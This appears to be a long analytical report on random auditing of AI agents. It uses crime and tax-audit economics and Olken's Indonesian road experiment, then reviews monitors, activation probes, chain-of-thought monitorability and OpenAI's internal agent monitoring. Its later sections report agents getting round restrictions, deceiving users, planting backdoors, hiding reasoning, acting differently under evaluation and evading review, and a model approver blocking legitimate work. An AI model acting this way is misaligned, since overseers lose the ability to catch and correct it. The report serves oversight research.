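An audit that flags 30% of bad actions and 20% of harmless ones therefore deters no better than one that flags 10% of bad actions and no harmless ones. The first audit also penalizes some honest people, and the penalty is meant to be hundreds of times the gain from cheating.

The selection also has to be unpredictable. If an agency audits 5% of projects and everyone knows in advance which ones, those projects are certain to be audited and the other 95% face no deterrent.

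### Auditing what an agent reports

In many cases, unlike in Becker's model, the overseer first receives a report and can use it to decide whether to check. Robert Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification* describes a lender who finances a business. Only the owner can see for free how much the business earned, and the lender has to pay to verify it. If owners could repay less just by reporting poor earnings, they all would. When the contract fixes in advance which reports lead to verification, the best arrangement resembles ordinary debt. The owner repays a fixed sum, and the lender verifies the earnings only if the owner reports being unable to pay, in which case the lender takes whatever the business has earned.

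Lying about poor earnings can be deterred without checking every report. Suppose an owner could keep an extra 100 by lying, a check costs 40, and the contract imposes a loss of 400 on anyone caught lying. Checking slightly more than a quarter of the poor reports makes lying unprofitable, because a quarter of 400 is 100. The average cost of checking falls from 40 to about 10 per poor report. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits can be optimal in settings of this kind, where the person reporting dislikes risk. In their model, it is also optimal to reward a person whose report is confirmed by an audit.

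Coding agents make reports too, such as the claim that all tests pass. The model is a reason to focus audits on the reports an agent could gain from making falsely. When training rewards finished tasks, those are mostly claims of success, so an agent's admission that it couldn't fix a bug needs less checking.

Both the theory of crime and the theory of verification assume that the overseer keeps auditing. But if the threat of an audit deters all cheating, every audit comes back clean, and the company will start to question the expense. If the audits then stop, the system has an incentive to cheat again. An overseer therefore has to commit to an audit rate in advance and not lower it because of a run of clean results, at least while the system still has something to gain from cheating.

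### Indonesian village roads

Deterrence might fail in practice if auditors take bribes or if nobody punishes what they find. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on this in 608 villages on Java. Each was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel, on an average budget of about $8,900. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of such projects.

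Olken randomly chose 283 villages that the agency would certainly audit, and they learned this after receiving the funds but before construction began. The other 325 kept the usual 4% chance of an audit. He assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other because officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other, and those without a guaranteed audit might have expected one too. The auditors presented their findings at an open village meeting, so an official who had stolen money risked public disgrace even though prosecutions were rare.

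To measure theft, Olken used a separate and much more laborious check on every village, audited or not. He didn't use the auditors' own findings because more audits would have produced more findings even if theft had fallen. Engineers dug ten core samples in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and interviewed workers about their pay. Olken compared the resulting estimate of the real cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so he also built four short test roads with a known quantity of material to learn how much goes missing without theft.

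In villages with the usual audit rate, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected to be audited for certain. Including smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the figures were 29.1% and 19.9%. Only this second difference is statistically significant by the conventional threshold, which the first narrowly misses. One analysis of the road figures gives a smaller effect of 4.8 percentage points, which chance could explain. Olken puts the reduction at about eight points, or roughly 30% of the original level, and cautions that the levels of missing spending depend on his estimates of normal losses.

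The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already received an audit during construction showed no significantly larger reduction than villages still waiting for one.

### Why a certain audit still left a fifth of the money missing

With p at 100%, the remaining theft must be due to a low d or a low F. Olken finds evidence for both. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but mostly procedural ones. Half the villages kept their expenditure ledger incorrectly, 38% had not followed the tendering rules, and 28% lacked proper documents for the delivery of materials. Missing paperwork is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and few if any cases had enough evidence to prosecute.

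Villages that the auditors scored higher on administration had less money missing by the engineers' estimates, on average 5.5 points less for each standard deviation. But the auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road did not predict missing money. For deterrence, d should be the chance that an audit produces evidence that somebody will act on, which can be far lower than the chance that it arouses suspicion.

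The size of the penalty mattered too. Audits reduced missing spending most where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had the most to lose from a public finding. Olken estimated that about 6% of spending was missing in the audited villages in that group.

Some of the corruption may have shifted to hiring, because the auditors checked the accounts and the construction site but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became about eight percentage points more likely to work on the project for pay, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Olken thinks favouritism is a more likely explanation than officials trusting their relatives to work hard, partly because workers with many other social ties did not gain in the same way, but he calls the evidence suggestive.

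A similar shift could happen in a coding agent. If every audit checks the tests and none checks for needless dependencies, training on the results will shift problems from the tests to the dependencies. Varying what the audits check, as well as which actions they examine, should make this shift less likely.

Olken also tested monitoring by many untrained people. In some villages he distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which the team accounted for its spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the overall share of missing money fell by at most three percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The invitations reduced missing wages but had no measurable effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the budget. He suggests that workers had a personal reason to defend their own pay, but nobody in particular had a reason to check the materials.

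Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads, who belonged to the village government, handed them out, the comments were more favourable. An overseer has the same problem if it lets an agent choose which parts of its own log to submit.

### What the Indonesian audits cost

Each audit cost $335, or $366 including the value of the time villagers spent at meetings, and reduced theft by an estimated $468. When Olken also counts the longer life of better roads and the economic cost of raising taxes, he estimates a net benefit of about $245 per village.

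An audit thus cost about 4% as much as the project it examined. In the terms used for AI, r was about 0.04, so auditing every project added an overhead of about 4%. This is the opposite of a design with r = 100 and an audit rate of 0.2%. The experiment is good evidence that a higher audit rate deters people, but it can't show whether a few very thorough audits would have done better than many ordinary ones.

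It also compares only two audit rates, 4% and 100%. Olken suspects that a rate of 50% or even 25% might achieve most of the effect, and he points to a study by Nagin and co-authors in which closer monitoring of call-centre employees had diminishing returns. Costs rise roughly in line with the number of audits. If a 25% rate had achieved even half the reduction, it would have saved about $234 per village for an extra $70 or so, but this is a guess because nobody tested that rate.

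### Tax audits in Denmark and the United States

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied tax enforcement with a stratified, representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The first stage shows how much people evade and how an audit changes their later behaviour, while the letters isolate the effect of the threat.

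Evasion was close to zero for income that an employer or a bank also reported to the authority, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. An earlier audit and a threatening letter each increased the income that people reported themselves, but neither affected the income that others reported for them.

The thorough audits changed behaviour only where there was no independent record to check the tax return against. Where such a record exists, an automatic comparison covers every return, costs very little and leaves the taxpayer little room to cheat. For a coding agent, a log of its commands is like an employer's report if the surrounding software writes the log and the agent can't edit it. The agent's explanation of why it made a change is closer to self-reported income. A developer may gain more by independently recording some of what it now learns only from the agent than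 by raising the audit rate.

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much money US tax audits bring in by combining the tax authority's internal accounts with logs of individual audits for the tax years 2010 to 2014. On average, a dollar spent on auditing initially raised $2.17. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025), two of the paper's four authors, give an initial return of $3.20 per dollar for taxpayers between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income. Audits of high-income taxpayers cost more, but the additional revenue more than covered the difference.

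To estimate how an audit affects what a person pays later, Boning and colleagues used audits that the authority had assigned at random. Ordinary audits would have been misleading, because the authority selects people who look suspicious, and those people might have paid differently in later years anyway. The later payments came to at least three times the revenue from the audit itself. With those payments included, a dollar spent on auditing people above the 90th percentile yields more than $12, and a dollar spent on people below the median yields $5.

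Boning and colleagues used a 40% fall in the number of audits between the tax years 2010 and 2014 to estimate what the marginal audits had been worth. Those audits returned more per dollar than the average audit, because they raised about as much revenue and economies of scale made them cheaper. This is consistent with Olken's suspicion of diminishing returns, because the US authority audits a small share of taxpayers. An extra audit can be worth a lot at that level even if raising the audit rate from 99% to 100% would be worth little.

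Of the three, the American results come closest to evidence that more expensive audits can be worth the money. However, rich and poor taxpayers' returns differ in how much money is at stake as well as in how much work the audit takes. The data don't show what would happen if the authority spent ten times as much on the same return. Revenue is also a lenient measure of an audit's success, because a government can collect unpaid tax years later with interest.

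### From fines to training

During training, a developer can replace a fine with a penalty F, subtracted from the model's score whenever an audit recognises a bad action. If a shortcut raises the score by g, its average effect on the score is g − pdF, and training that raises the average score will discourage the shortcut when pdF exceeds g. Becker's inequality therefore holds even for a model that has no information about audits and no fear of punishment. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.1 to a score that runs from 0 to 1. With an audit rate p of 1% and a detection rate d of 0.8, the penalty has to exceed 12.5, many times the score's full range.

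Penalties affect people and models differently. The Indonesian officials stole less as soon as they expected an audit, before anyone had punished them. A model that learns only from its scores has to take the shortcut and lose points for it before the penalty can change its behaviour. In the example, the first penalty comes on the 125th shortcut on average, and training rewards every one before that. If the shortcut comes up only 50 times in the whole training run, there is a 67% chance that no audit ever penalises it. Training then only reinforces the shortcut, even though the penalty is large enough on average to outweigh the reward.

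A language model might also respond to a warning in its instructions that someone may audit its work. The field experiments can't show how much, since they tested people, who have jobs, savings and reputations to lose. A deployed model loses nothing when an audit catches it unless the developer then retrains or withdraws it. That prospect could deter a model that understood its situation and had goals that retraining would frustrate, but it would not deter a model that merely had a bad habit.

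### Many copies of one model

Catching one corrupt village team reveals little about the team in the next village. But copies of a model share their weights, so if one sabotages a task, the others would probably do the same in the same circumstances. This makes each random audit more useful in two ways.

The bad actions of all the copies count towards the same k. If 1,000 copies each misbehave once, and the overseer audits a random 0.2% of actions and recognises every bad one it audits, each copy has a 99.8% chance of escaping, but the chance of catching at least one is about 86%. The developer can then correct all 1,000 by changing one model, whereas a tax authority that finds one evader still has to find the others.

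A developer who has saved the state of an agent's session can also run the model from that point 1,000 times, whereas nobody can replay events in a village to see how often its officials steal. If the model misbehaves in 300 of the runs, the misbehavior is a stable tendency. If it misbehaves once, the original action was probably a rare accident, although rare accidents also matter across ten million actions. Rerunning works only if the developer can recreate the outside systems that the agent was using.

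Because the copies share weights, if one has learned a way of hiding a vulnerability that the overseer doesn't recognise, they all have, and d is zero for every copy. The copies may also share a rare trigger for misbehaviour, such as a particular kind of customer or a particular date. Until the trigger occurs, k is zero and their record is as clean as a safe model's.

### A single irreversible act

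Random audits help least when one bad action is enough to cause the harm. Even if every audit is perfect and happens before the action takes effect, the overseer must audit half of all actions to halve the expected harm.

Deterrence helps less here as well. The threat of retraining deters a model only if the developer will still be able to retrain it. An agent that managed to copy itself to a computer outside the company's control might escape the penalty, so F would be close to zero for the act that matters most.

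Sampling can still help indirectly if the catastrophic act shares a cause with smaller, more frequent ones. A model that sometimes ignores limits on its permissions may do so harmlessly hundreds of times before it does so with a production database, and a random sample can find some of those harmless cases. If the model misbehaves only once, there are no smaller violations to find.

Auditing every irreversible action before it takes effect is practical if such actions are rare. If s is the share of actions that are irreversible, auditing all of them adds a compute overhead of s × r. With one irreversible action in 10,000 and r = 1,000, the overhead is 10%, compared with 20% for auditing a 0.2% sample of all actions at r = 100. This depends on recognising the irreversible actions beforehand. If the filter that identifies them misses one in ten, the missed actions are audited only at the general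 sampling rate, and at 0.2% the overseer will almost never see them in time.

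## Controlled experiments: does more compute make a better auditor?

Theory does not settle how fast the detection rate d rises with the cost ratio r, but experiments can measure it. Researchers collect actions whose quality they know, such as mathematical solutions with an answer key or programs with a planted flaw. They give these to a reviewer and count how many bad ones it catches and how many good ones it flags.

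A reviewer can use extra compute to reason for longer, to check the same action repeatedly and combine the verdicts, or to gather evidence by reading related files and running the code. A developer can also use a larger model as the reviewer. All of these raise r, but there is no reason to expect each to raise d by the same amount.

### Checking the same answer many times

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much repeated checks help when the action being audited is a worked solution to a mathematical problem. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, write up to 256 solutions to each of 128 high-school competition problems. A copy of the model, trained as a checker, then wrote up to 32 separate critiques of each solution, each ending in a verdict. The solution with the best average verdict became the final answer.

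The rival method does no checking. It generates more solutions and takes the most common answer. To compare the two fairly, Singhi and colleagues counted all the compute. With S solutions and V checks of each, the total is proportional to

S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their trained checker had λ = 2, so 32 checks of a solution amount to r = 64.

When Singhi and colleagues compared checking with majority voting at equal compute, voting did better at low compute budgets. Checking needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. With 32 checks per solution, checking matched the majority vote with a quarter as many solutions, but each solution took 65 times as much compute, so the total was still about 16 times as high.

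Checking helped more on hard problems, where it gave a relative improvement of up to 30% over voting. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so a developer who wants better answers has to put further compute into something else. A trained checker needed much less compute to reach the same accuracy as an untrained one, which modestly supports Steinhardt's proposal to train specialist overseers. Singhi and colleagues found similar patterns with other model families, with a 70-billion-parameter model, and on science questions.

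These compute requirements don't transfer directly to audits. Voting works only when many solutions end in the same short answer, and two sound code changes rarely match line for line, so voting isn't a low-compute alternative to auditing code. An auditor also has to decide whether one particular action was bad, rather than pick the best of 256 candidates. A checker with the same ability and evidence as the solver, and no tools, gets slowly diminishing returns from looking again, and that result does seem to carry over.

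### Reading more than the change itself

OpenAI's automated code reviewer audits pull requests, using compute to gather a wider range of evidence. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that severe bugs could enter AI-written code by accident or on purpose. They present code review as one of several monitors, with others covering the agent's reasoning, actions and internal activity.

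Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that the reviewer covered every internal pull request at OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. When every change is audited, the overhead equals r, so such a reviewer has to use little compute per change. She also reported that a reviewer with access to the whole repository did significantly better than one that saw only the diff, the list of lines that changed. That makes sense for many bugs. If a change makes a function return seconds instead of milliseconds, reading the diff 32 times wouldn't reveal the fault, because it is visible only in the files that call the function.

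The approval figure is weak evidence about d because developers can't react to a bug that nobody mentioned. A reviewer that commented only when it was certain would get good reactions while missing most problems. Trębacz noted that real use exposed complications that fixed benchmarks had missed.

### A text monitor against a nearly free probe

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports more detailed cost measurements. The action is a single step by an agent, usually a tool call. The study uses 24 kinds of task, such as exporting data or granting someone access. Each has two versions that differ in one fact, for example whether a line of policy permits or forbids the critical step. The tools are mock-ups, so the software records exactly when an agent breaks the rule. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, worked through more than 200,000 episodes.

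The two monitors that matter most here are a language model, which reads the history and the agent's chain of thought (about 4,000 tokens for each action), and an activation probe, which reads the agent's internal activity just before the agent writes the tool call. Fayyazi and colleagues trained the probe on examples where the rules allow the same action, to keep it from simply recognising risky types of action.

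The table gives the cost per action in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation.

| Agent | Architecture | Agent's own turn | Text monitor | Cost ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | dense | 3.2 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 4.0 |
| Muse | dense | 1.4 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4 | mixture of experts | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 41.2 |
| gpt-oss | mixture of experts | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 63.9 |

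The monitor uses nearly the same amount of compute in every row, while the compute for the agents' own turns varies by a factor of about 19. A language model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. A *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token, while a *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks, called experts. The Gemma-4 model is a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, of which it uses about 4 billion per token. The Qwen3.8 model is dense and uses all 27 billion of its parameters, nearly seven times as many. The rest of the gap between these two probably comes from the length of their turns.

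An audit at r = 64 can be no more thorough than one at r = 4. If a company replaces a dense agent with a mixture-of-experts agent and keeps the same monitor, r may rise tenfold with no change in the monitor's input or the length of its reasoning. Differences in r between companies therefore don't reliably measure differences in audit effort.

Running the text monitor on every action would take 4 to 64 times as much compute as taking the actions. Running it on a 1% sample would add 4% to 64% to the compute used for acting. These are best-case figures because they assume that the monitor can reuse its processing of text it has already read. The probe needs about a hundred-millionth of the compute of the agent's turn. Its check took less than a tenth of a second, compared with 33 seconds for a call to the text monitor.

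Fayyazi and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random bad case than to a random good one from the same kind of task. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their comparison also includes a simple text classifier trained on the same tasks.

| What the monitor has to do | Probe | Trained text classifier | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
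| Forecast a violation just after the agent reads the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Tell a violation from the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Tell a violation from the same action when allowed | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Forecast a false report when the agent has instructions to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

Across all violations and harmless actions, the text monitor was slightly more accurate than the probe, by 0.022. When Fayyazi and colleagues used each monitor to stop actions at the same false-positive rate, the two prevented about the same number of violations. They claim the probe has an advantage in cost and timing, but not in accuracy once the agent has written out its plan.

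A billion times more compute therefore helped very little at the moment of decision. But the comparison favors the probe, because the agent has already done the compute-heavy work of reading the task and weighing the rule, and the probe reads off the result. The probe also had training examples from the same family of tasks, while the text monitor had only instructions. The experiment didn't test the text monitor with ten times as long to think, so it can't show what a more thorough audit would have caught.

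The probe responds to the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised, so it can miss an unauthorised action that the agent believes is allowed. This happened in AgentDojo, a separate benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text that an agent reads. Agents accepted instructions signed in the user's name as real, and the probe didn't respond. After Fayyazi and colleagues recalibrated it on 29 tasks, the defence cut successful attacks on Gemma-4 from 11.7% to 5.7% and on gpt-oss from 28.5% to 17.5%. The probe would presumably also miss an ordinary bug that the agent hasn't noticed, so a company would still need reviewers who examine the code.

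### The probe as a first stage

Fayyazi and colleagues also used the probe to trigger escalating interventions. At the first alarm in an episode, the software nudged the agent's internal activity away from the violation and had it rewrite the step. At every later alarm, an approver decided whether the proposed action could run. The violation rates are high because these trials started just before a known violation. Violations fell from 70% of episodes to 9% for Gemma-4, from 41% to 7% for Qwen3.8 and from 35% to 20% for Muse, but only from 78% to 60% for gpt-oss. The agents still completed about as much of their authorised work.

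Intervening only once was much less effective than it first looked. For Gemma-4, rewriting a single step seemed to reduce violations from 41% to about 6%, but 70% of the apparently prevented violations happened within the next six turns. Scoring one action at a time would not have revealed this.

The approver in these trials was a simulated authority that applied the task's own rule, so the second stage made no errors of judgement. Fayyazi and colleagues also report a test on logged requests with a model as the approver. The model blocked legitimate work when it had to deny every unclear case. When it could pass them to a person instead, it kept the gains, and the person saw 25% of the requests.

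Fayyazi and colleagues set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 10% of authorised critical actions. If a deployed probe flagged 10% of all actions and sent each to a text monitor at r = 41, the overhead would be about 400%. To keep the overhead within 20%, the probe could flag only about one action in 200. Most ordinary actions look less like violations than authorised critical actions, so the flag rate in deployment should be well below 10%, but a company would have to measure it on its own traffic.

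### Predicting a refusal from the reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found a clearer advantage for probes. They used small open reasoning models whose extra training on science and mathematics had weakened their refusals. The audited action was a model's answer to a harmful request. Each monitor saw the request and the model's chain of thought, and predicted whether the model would then refuse. This is hard because the chain of thought can contradict the answer. In one case, a model wrote that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, and then answered.

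Chan and colleagues scored the monitors by F1, which combines the share of a monitor's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts, a linear probe scored 69.1 and GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model reading the text, scored 52.1. The gap was similar on two other benchmarks.

In a smaller comparison with 60 test cases, the larger GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. Interviews suggested that they had picked up irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning. One said that studying the examples fully would have taken 20 hours. Seven people in two groups can't establish much, but the result is a reason not to assume that people judge reasoning text better when they put in more effort.

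The probe's advantage was less uniform than the F1 scores suggest. On a second measure, which doesn't depend on the monitor's cut-off, a text classifier beat the probe by 61.1 to 54.2 on a Llama-based model and roughly tied with it on a Qwen-based one. The monitors also had to work without the final answer, whereas an auditor who arrives afterwards can read it to see whether the model refused.

The probe was most useful in this experiment as an early warning. After 20 sentences of reasoning, it could predict the outcome of a response that came up to 50 sentences later. Fayyazi and colleagues similarly found that their probe outperformed the text monitors before the agent had written its plan, but not afterwards. Both results support using probes to stop an action in progress more than they support using them to replace a text review after the fact.

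### When the agent outclasses its auditor

Extra compute may not help if the agent is much more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the study behind IAIFI's summary of four oversight games, tried to measure this. In each game, one model plays a "Houdini" that tries to defeat oversight, and another plays a "Guard" that tries to stop it. Many models take both roles. From the results, Engels and colleagues gave every model a rating for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

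chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, as measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

The game closest to a code audit is Backdoor Code. The Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a short competition program, which must still pass its original tests but give a wrong output on an input the Houdini chose. The Guard reads the program and decides whether to flag it. Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did, which suggests that auditing may get harder as models get stronger.

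Stronger models did better as Houdini because their backdoors were more likely to work. A Houdini loses if its backdoor doesn't work, and weaker models often failed at that step. Among programs with a working backdoor, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard. In the terms used for audits, d did not fall as the attacker improved, at least over this range of models. But Engels and colleagues caution that the planted backdoors were often obvious to people, and that real attacks can spread across several files. Stronger models may have an advantage in such attacks that an experiment with single short programs would not show.

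Debate gave the opposite result. The Guard here is a judge that reads two models' arguments about a question. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. This held on three of the four question sets.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted ratings to estimate how often *nested* oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each have only a 51% chance of all succeeding. With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames (a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company). The rates are lower for larger gaps.

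These figures are calculated from fitted lines, and the Wargames figure depends on a language model's judgment of whether an imaginary escape succeeded. They also compare different models, not different amounts of effort by one model. For a Guard that trails by 400 points, no realistic budget would close the gap if ten times as much reasoning added 50 points, but a high r would be very attractive if it added 300. The gain from extra reasoning would be worth measuring, and it probably differs between debate and code.

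### Auditors that share the agent's mistakes

An overseer can avoid a capability gap by using the agent's own model, or a closely related one, as the auditor. OpenAI did this with code review, and Trębacz says the reviewer and the generator are both part of its Codex model. The auditor may then make the same mistakes as the agent.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, describes a test by UK AISI. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation in a security simulation. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought.

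With more text to process, the auditor's d fell from 0.81 to 0.49. At an audit rate of 1%, the agent could commit about 141 violations, up from about 85, before the overseer had an even chance of catching one.

The cause is uncertain. The agent's reasoning may have contained a justification that a similar model accepted, or the extra text may have made the evidence harder to find. According to Exame, OpenAI's system card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests) gives neither an explanation nor the number of records. AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. A model from another company could have helped test this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

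The result also conflicts with OpenAI's earlier report that monitoring the chain of thought works far better than monitoring actions alone, and Exame mentions other experiments in which the reasoning revealed problems that weren't visible in the actions. Until someone explains the difference, an overseer could run one audit with the reasoning and one without, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. That would use more compute and produce more false positives, but a persuasive explanation could no longer override an alarm raised by the actions alone.

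Repeated checking also helps less when the checks make the same mistakes. Suppose each check has a 60% chance of catching a bad action, independently of the other checks. A majority vote of 31 checks then catches it about 87% of the time. Now suppose half of the bad actions are easy to catch, with a 90% chance per check, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. One check catches half of the bad actions on average. A majority vote of 31 checks uses 31 times as much compute and still catches half, because it catches nearly all the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones.

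Counting an alarm from any one of 31 checks as a detection would catch most of the hard cases, but it would also flag about 96% of harmless actions if each check flags 10% of them at random. An auditor that has different training or runs the code is more likely to find the hard cases without so many false alarms.

### Reasoning text that reveals less

Audits that rely on the chain of thought may also be getting harder, because newer models seem to put less of what matters into it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties behind monitorability are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report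 on AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of the tests measured how hard a mathematical problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take the student an estimated 6 minutes. If a model can do that much work silently, it can also make a fairly complicated decision without leaving any reasoning for an auditor to read.

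Models also have more control over what they write. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which draws on more than 13,000 tasks. When its reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, Astra changed its chain of thought as instructed 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models managed this far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In AISI's tests, recent models still had difficulty leaving out specified content over tens of thousands of words. Those models were explicitly instructed to do so, and AISI gives no figure for how often models do this unprompted.

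Falling back on monitoring actions alone doesn't fully solve the problem. 凤凰网 also reports that recent models got past action-only monitors in a simulation more often than earlier models did.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the decline in monitorability comes partly from ordinary progress. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

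A fall in monitorability makes other safety results harder to interpret. Financial Express reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the number of flags depends on both the number of bad actions and d, Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the auditor may have become half as good at recognising bad actions. Planting known failures in both models' records would help distinguish these explanations.

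Shorter reasoning also distorts the compute ratio r. An agent that solves a task without writing out its steps uses less compute, so an audit that uses a fixed amount of compute has a higher r even though the auditor has less evidence. Reading the same short record for longer is unlikely to make up for the missing evidence. Running the code and comparing the agent's claims with logs that it can't edit would probably be a better use of the compute. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out.

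### What planted failures can show

To measure d, researchers need to know which actions were bad without relying on the reviewer. Nobody can count the sabotage that every reviewer missed in a real codebase, so researchers tend to use problems with answer keys, mock tools and backdoors that they had a model write.

Tests of this kind usually contain a far higher share of bad actions than real work does. In the main test by Fayyazi and colleagues, about 7% of the actions were violations. At that rate, if a reviewer catches 90% of violations and flags 10% of harmless actions, about 41% of its alarms are correct. If only one action in 10,000 is bad, the same reviewer raises roughly 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Its d and false-positive rate are unchanged, but a monitor that looked useful in the experiment would raise more alarms than people could follow up.

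The agents may also behave differently in a test. In one pre-release test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reports. In an OpenAI study cited by Exame, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. A model that suspects a test may avoid a violation it would otherwise commit, or explain itself more carefully. In either case, auditors would be practising on records that differ from the ones they need to judge.

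Planted failures are most informative when the reviewer misses them. If the reviewer overlooks a backdoor that most programmers would notice, the company can reject it without a harder test. A reviewer that catches 50 out of 50 planted backdoors could still miss up to about 6% of similar ones, by the rule of three, and its miss rate could be anything for kinds of backdoor that nobody thought to plant.

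## Deployed systems that escalate to expensive review

OpenAI has described how it monitors its own agents in enough detail to show roughly where the compute goes. In March 2026, the system reviewed each session once, after it finished. By October, it had four layers, each using more compute on fewer cases than the one before. An action here usually means one turn of an agent, which is everything it does between receiving an instruction and handing back control. For the March system, it means a whole session, and for Anthropic's classifiers, it means one exchange with a user.

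### One review of every session

The March system monitored the coding agents that OpenAI's employees use. According to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, GPT-5.4 Thinking read the full record of each session at its highest reasoning setting. The system did not cover less than 0.1% of agent activity, mostly in custom or local set-ups. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that the review arrived about 30 minutes after the session. People saw only the sessions that looked suspicious.

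When the audit rate is close to 100%, the overhead is about equal to r, the ratio of the auditor's compute to the agent's. So r had to be modest, even with a frontier model at its highest setting as the auditor. If the reviewer is about as large as the agent and reads the session once, it processes roughly as many tokens as the agent did, plus its own reasoning, which puts r at around 1 in arithmetic operations. The ratio is lower in money, because hardware can read a finished text in parallel but has to write a new one token by token.

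The most common problems were agents getting around restrictions, deceiving users and concealing uncertainty. Each affected less than 1% of traffic, and OpenAI found no scheming or sabotage in real use. That last result is hard to interpret because OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in open-ended real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

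Coverage may have been lower than OpenAI believed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the version of the system that ran until 21 July. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says they found several ways to avoid review, and that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. That would be about 100 times the share OpenAI believed it was missing. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems.

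### The August expansion

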